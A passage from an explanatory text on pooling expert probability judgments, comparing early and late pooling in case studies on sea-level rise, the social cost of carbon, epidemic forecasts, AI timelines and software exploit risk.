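The reported figure is 46.7 with independence and 55.3 with dependence, so the second procedure has about 40% more variance.

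Kurowicka and colleagues attribute the difference to dependence, but the second procedure changes two things. It includes the dependence each expert described, and it no longer mixes one expert's discharge with another's run-off. The two experts with the most weight, 58% between them, expected average totals of 79 and 43 centimetres. If the same experts tend to give higher values for several processes, keeping each expert's answers together widens the forecast even when every expert regards the processes as independent. A third calculation would separate the two effects by keeping each expert's answers together but drawing that expert's values for the different processes independently.

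Other choices mattered at least as much. Switching from equal to performance weights lowered the 95th percentile by 24 centimetres in the independent version. Among the eight experts who received any weight, individual 95th percentiles ranged from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres. In an earlier trial with nine experts, for 3°C of warming, the same switch lowered the 95th percentile from 112 to 72 centimetres, and including dependence then raised it to about 79.

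Dependence between the ice sheets makes a larger absolute difference when the forecast is larger. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, Bamber and colleagues report a 95th percentile of 966 centimetres with dependence and 823 if the three ice sheets are independent. Adding the three sheets' own 95th percentiles would give 1,208, which is right only if all three always reach their extremes together.

The available models could not always match the experts' answers about dependence. One expert thought that run-off and accumulation in Greenland were unrelated in general but strongly related at the extremes, and that each was strongly related to discharge. The expert gave a 0.7 probability that discharge and run-off would be extreme together, but the closest model that Kurowicka and colleagues could fit gave 0.47. So late pooling preserved each expert's views only as far as the dependence models could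 represent them.

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed an earlier round of the same research, a 2013 ice-sheet elicitation, by fitting a smooth curve through the experts' percentiles. They called the result a consensus distribution. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments…"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that if the curve was fitted by least squares, this was just an unusual way of averaging quantiles, a method that had shown poor accuracy on other expert panels. The supplement to the 2019 study includes an explicit instruction not to average quantiles.

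### Economic growth, emissions and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon depends on incomes and emissions over the next three centuries. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, built projections of both from statistical models and two expert panels (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021, *The Social Cost of Carbon*).

Ten economists each gave five percentiles for income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The researchers fitted a curve to each economist's answers for each year, then averaged the cumulative distributions year by year, which is a linear pool. They left out one economist, whose percentiles allowed for the end of civilisation and pulled the pool towards extreme values. They also asked the panel to ignore future damage from climate change, because a later part of the model would subtract it.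 Several economists replied that they couldn't cleanly remove this damage from their forecasts, so the final calculation may count some of it twice.

Pooling each year separately does not determine which incomes in 2100 go with which incomes in 2300. The researchers linked the years using 2,000 simulated growth paths from a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson. Apart from trimming some extreme values, they changed only the paths' probabilities, adjusting them repeatedly as in probabilistic inversion until the paths matched the target percentiles for every year. The targets combined the experts' pooled forecasts with those of the statistical model. The experts' share rose linearly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, so it was about 41% in 2100.

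The link between one year and the next therefore comes mainly from the statistical model. An economist who expected a boom followed by stagnation influenced the range for each year, but the procedure didn't preserve that sequence. Rennert and colleagues add in their appendix that the performance weights depend on the variable. An economist could then have more weight in 2050 than in 2300, in which case no mixture of the economists' complete forecasts would reproduce the pooled percentiles. Weights with an optimised cut-off would have avoided this problem by giving one economist all the weight. The researchers rejected that version because the result depended too heavily on one person, and used six economists instead.

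A second panel of ten experts judged greenhouse gas emissions. For carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, they gave percentiles for five dates at each of five levels of income, which preserved their views on how growth and emissions are related. The researchers again averaged the experts' cumulative distributions for each date and income level. The computer produced each emissions path by drawing one percentile at random and using that percentile of the pooled distribution at every date, so a path at the 90th percentile in 2050 is still at the 90th in 2300.

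This rule works well if experts who expect high emissions early also expect them later. But several panel members thought that rapid economic growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then probably lead to rapid decarbonisation. For example, given the same level of growth, one hypothetical expert might be certain that emissions will be 60 billion tons a year in 2050 and fall steadily to zero by 2150, while another is certain that they will stay at 20 billion tons a year. Their totals for 2050 to 2150 would be 3,000 and 2,000 billion tons.

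With equal weights, the upper half of the pooled distribution is at 60 in 2050, 30 in 2100 and 20 in 2150, and the lower half is at 20, 20 and then zero. Following a fixed percentile across the dates therefore gives a total of 3,500 billion tons in the upper half and 1,500 billion in the lower half. The mean is still 2,500 billion, but the range is twice as wide as the experts' own, and neither path matches either expert's. If one expert had been higher than the other at every date, following percentiles would have reproduced both experts' paths.

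The computer also drew one percentile for fossil and industrial emissions and, independently, another for the carbon that forests, soils and new technology would add or remove. Some experts wanted to link the two because they expected society to remove more carbon if it had emitted more. According to the appendix, linking them would have narrowed the range of net emissions. So assuming independence overstated the uncertainty here, whereas it understated it in the ice-sheet study.

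The researchers could have pooled the experts' forecasts afterwards for part of the calculation, because they simulated emissions and temperatures from each expert's answers alone. They did this during the interviews, showed each expert the results and allowed changes. The experts generally found that the results matched what they had meant. The researchers used these runs to check that each person's answers made sense together, but used the pooled inputs for the published projections.

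Using late pooling to estimate the social cost of carbon would be harder because one panel judged growth and another judged emissions. Six growth experts and ten emissions experts make 60 pairs, few enough to run the model on each. But the growth experts would also have to say how income in one period depends on income in another, or accept the dependence given by the statistical model. Late pooling could raise or lower the estimated social cost of carbon. Rennert and colleagues note that low-growth paths contribute a great deal to the estimate, partly because low growth means a low discount rate, so the result is sensitive to how often slow growth persists for centuries.

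### Epidemic forecasts

In an epidemic forecasting hub, separate teams run their own models and submit distributions for agreed outcomes, such as weekly deaths. The hub pools these forecasts rather than the models' inputs because it receives only the forecasts, and because inputs may not mean the same thing in every model. Suppose half the models assume that immunity is permanent and the other half assume that it fades after 26 weeks on average. Averaging the two rates, zero and 1/26 per week, gives 1/52 per week, which implies that immunity lasts a year on average, an assumption no team made.

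Multi-model projects must still choose a pooling rule. Howerton and colleagues note that these projects have variously averaged probabilities, averaged quantiles and weighted models by past performance. Past performance is no guide when a hub compares scenarios that may never happen, such as an epidemic with and without a new vaccine, so Howerton and colleagues used a simulation to see when each rule works.

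In one experiment, an imaginary disease spreads through 1,000 people over a year. Four models used different assumptions about how easily it spreads, and in one version of the experiment two of them also included fading immunity. If immunity is permanent, each person catches the disease at most once, so there can be no more than 1,000 cases. If it fades, the disease either dies out after the first wave or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000 cases.

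The linear pool kept a peak for each of these outcomes. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to 1,000–1,500 cases, between the outcomes the models predicted. The researchers then generated 10,000 outcomes under ten assumptions about the truth, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of them.

The result changed for the number of new cases in the worst week. That week usually comes in the first wave, before immunity fades, so the forecasts differed mainly because the models used different transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes overall, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates, which meant the models were scattered around the truth. The better pooling rule for the same four models therefore depends on which output the client needs.

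A fifth model with an extreme transmission rate made the linear pool much wider. Howerton and colleagues tried trimming, which drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. For the worst week, the trimmed pool beat the plain one on 69% of outcomes, though quantile averaging was best in most cases. Trimming can drop different models at different values, so the models no longer have fixed weights. When experts share one model, trimming their inputs could therefore give a different answer from trimming their forecasts.

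These results are favourable to the models in one respect, since every simulated truth lay within the range they covered. They also depend on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a forecast for being narrow as well as accurate. Cooke objects to using this family of scores for COVID-19 forecasts. In his example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who allows only values from 0 to 0.7 gets the same expected score as one who allows only values from 0.3 to 0.7, although the truth falls outside the second range twice as often. A hospital worried about running out of beds might reasonably judge the rules by how often they miss the extremes instead.

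### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters of AI have taken both approaches. The timelines forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 used explicit models to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. Each forecaster entered their own parameters, and the forecast reported each person's results separately. This is late pooling without the final step of combining the results, which readers can do themselves by taking a linear pool of the published distributions.

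*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, applied the approach that Sandberg and colleagues had used for the Fermi paradox. It multiplied the probabilities of several steps that would together lead to a catastrophe, drawing each step's probability from a set of survey answers. Critics objected that it sampled each input separately, so one simulated forecast could combine the views of several people.

The difference from late pooling can grow quickly with the number of steps, as it did for the plan with five hurdles. With two equally weighted respondents and six steps, only one draw in 32 would take all its answers from one person. The essay focused mainly on the shape of the distribution, which separate sampling can change along with the mean. How much separate sampling changed the published result depends on how consistently the real respondents were optimistic or pessimistic.

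### A pool reduced to one number

Analysts can also pool carefully and then discard most of the result. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) proposes a model of how often attackers will exploit flaws in an organisation's software. The model starts with published estimates of how likely each flaw is to be exploited anywhere in the world, then reduces them according to how well the organisation's defences work.

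At first, experts estimate how well a defence works. Each gives a median and a 90th percentile for the share of attacks the defence would stop, and the analyst fits a curve to the two numbers. The analyst then forms two linear pools, one with equal weights and one weighted by the experts' ratings of their own expertise, and finds the mean and median of each. The analyst enters the lowest of these four numbers into the model as the defence's effectiveness. Shaffer and Voicu chose the lowest to be cautious, and acknowledge that using a single value discards the variance.

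With a single defence and a single flaw, the choice is cautious. The chance that an attack gets through is one minus the effectiveness, and because that relationship is linear, an effectiveness value at or below the mean can't understate the average risk. But when several defences protect against the same kind of attack, the model multiplies these chances, and the same choice can then understate the average risk.

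Suppose three equally qualified experts judge two defences. Two are certain that each defence stops 90% of attacks, and the third is certain that each stops 30%. For each defence, the mean is 0.7 and the median is 0.9, so the model uses the lower value, 0.7, to be cautious. It then calculates that 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of attacks get past both. The experts' own forecasts are 1%, 1% and 49%, which average 17%. The model's 9% is about half that average, and it doesn't show the one-in-three chance that about half of all attacks succeed.

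Shaffer and Voicu tested whether the shortcut changes which repairs the model recommends first. They drew 1,000 sets of values from the distributions for five defences and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from single values. The top five repairs stayed the same, and the average agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The result applies to distributions that already contain the equivalent of at least 20 observations. An organisation with only its experts' opinions may have much wider distributions, and they suggest carrying the full uncertainty through to the output in that case.
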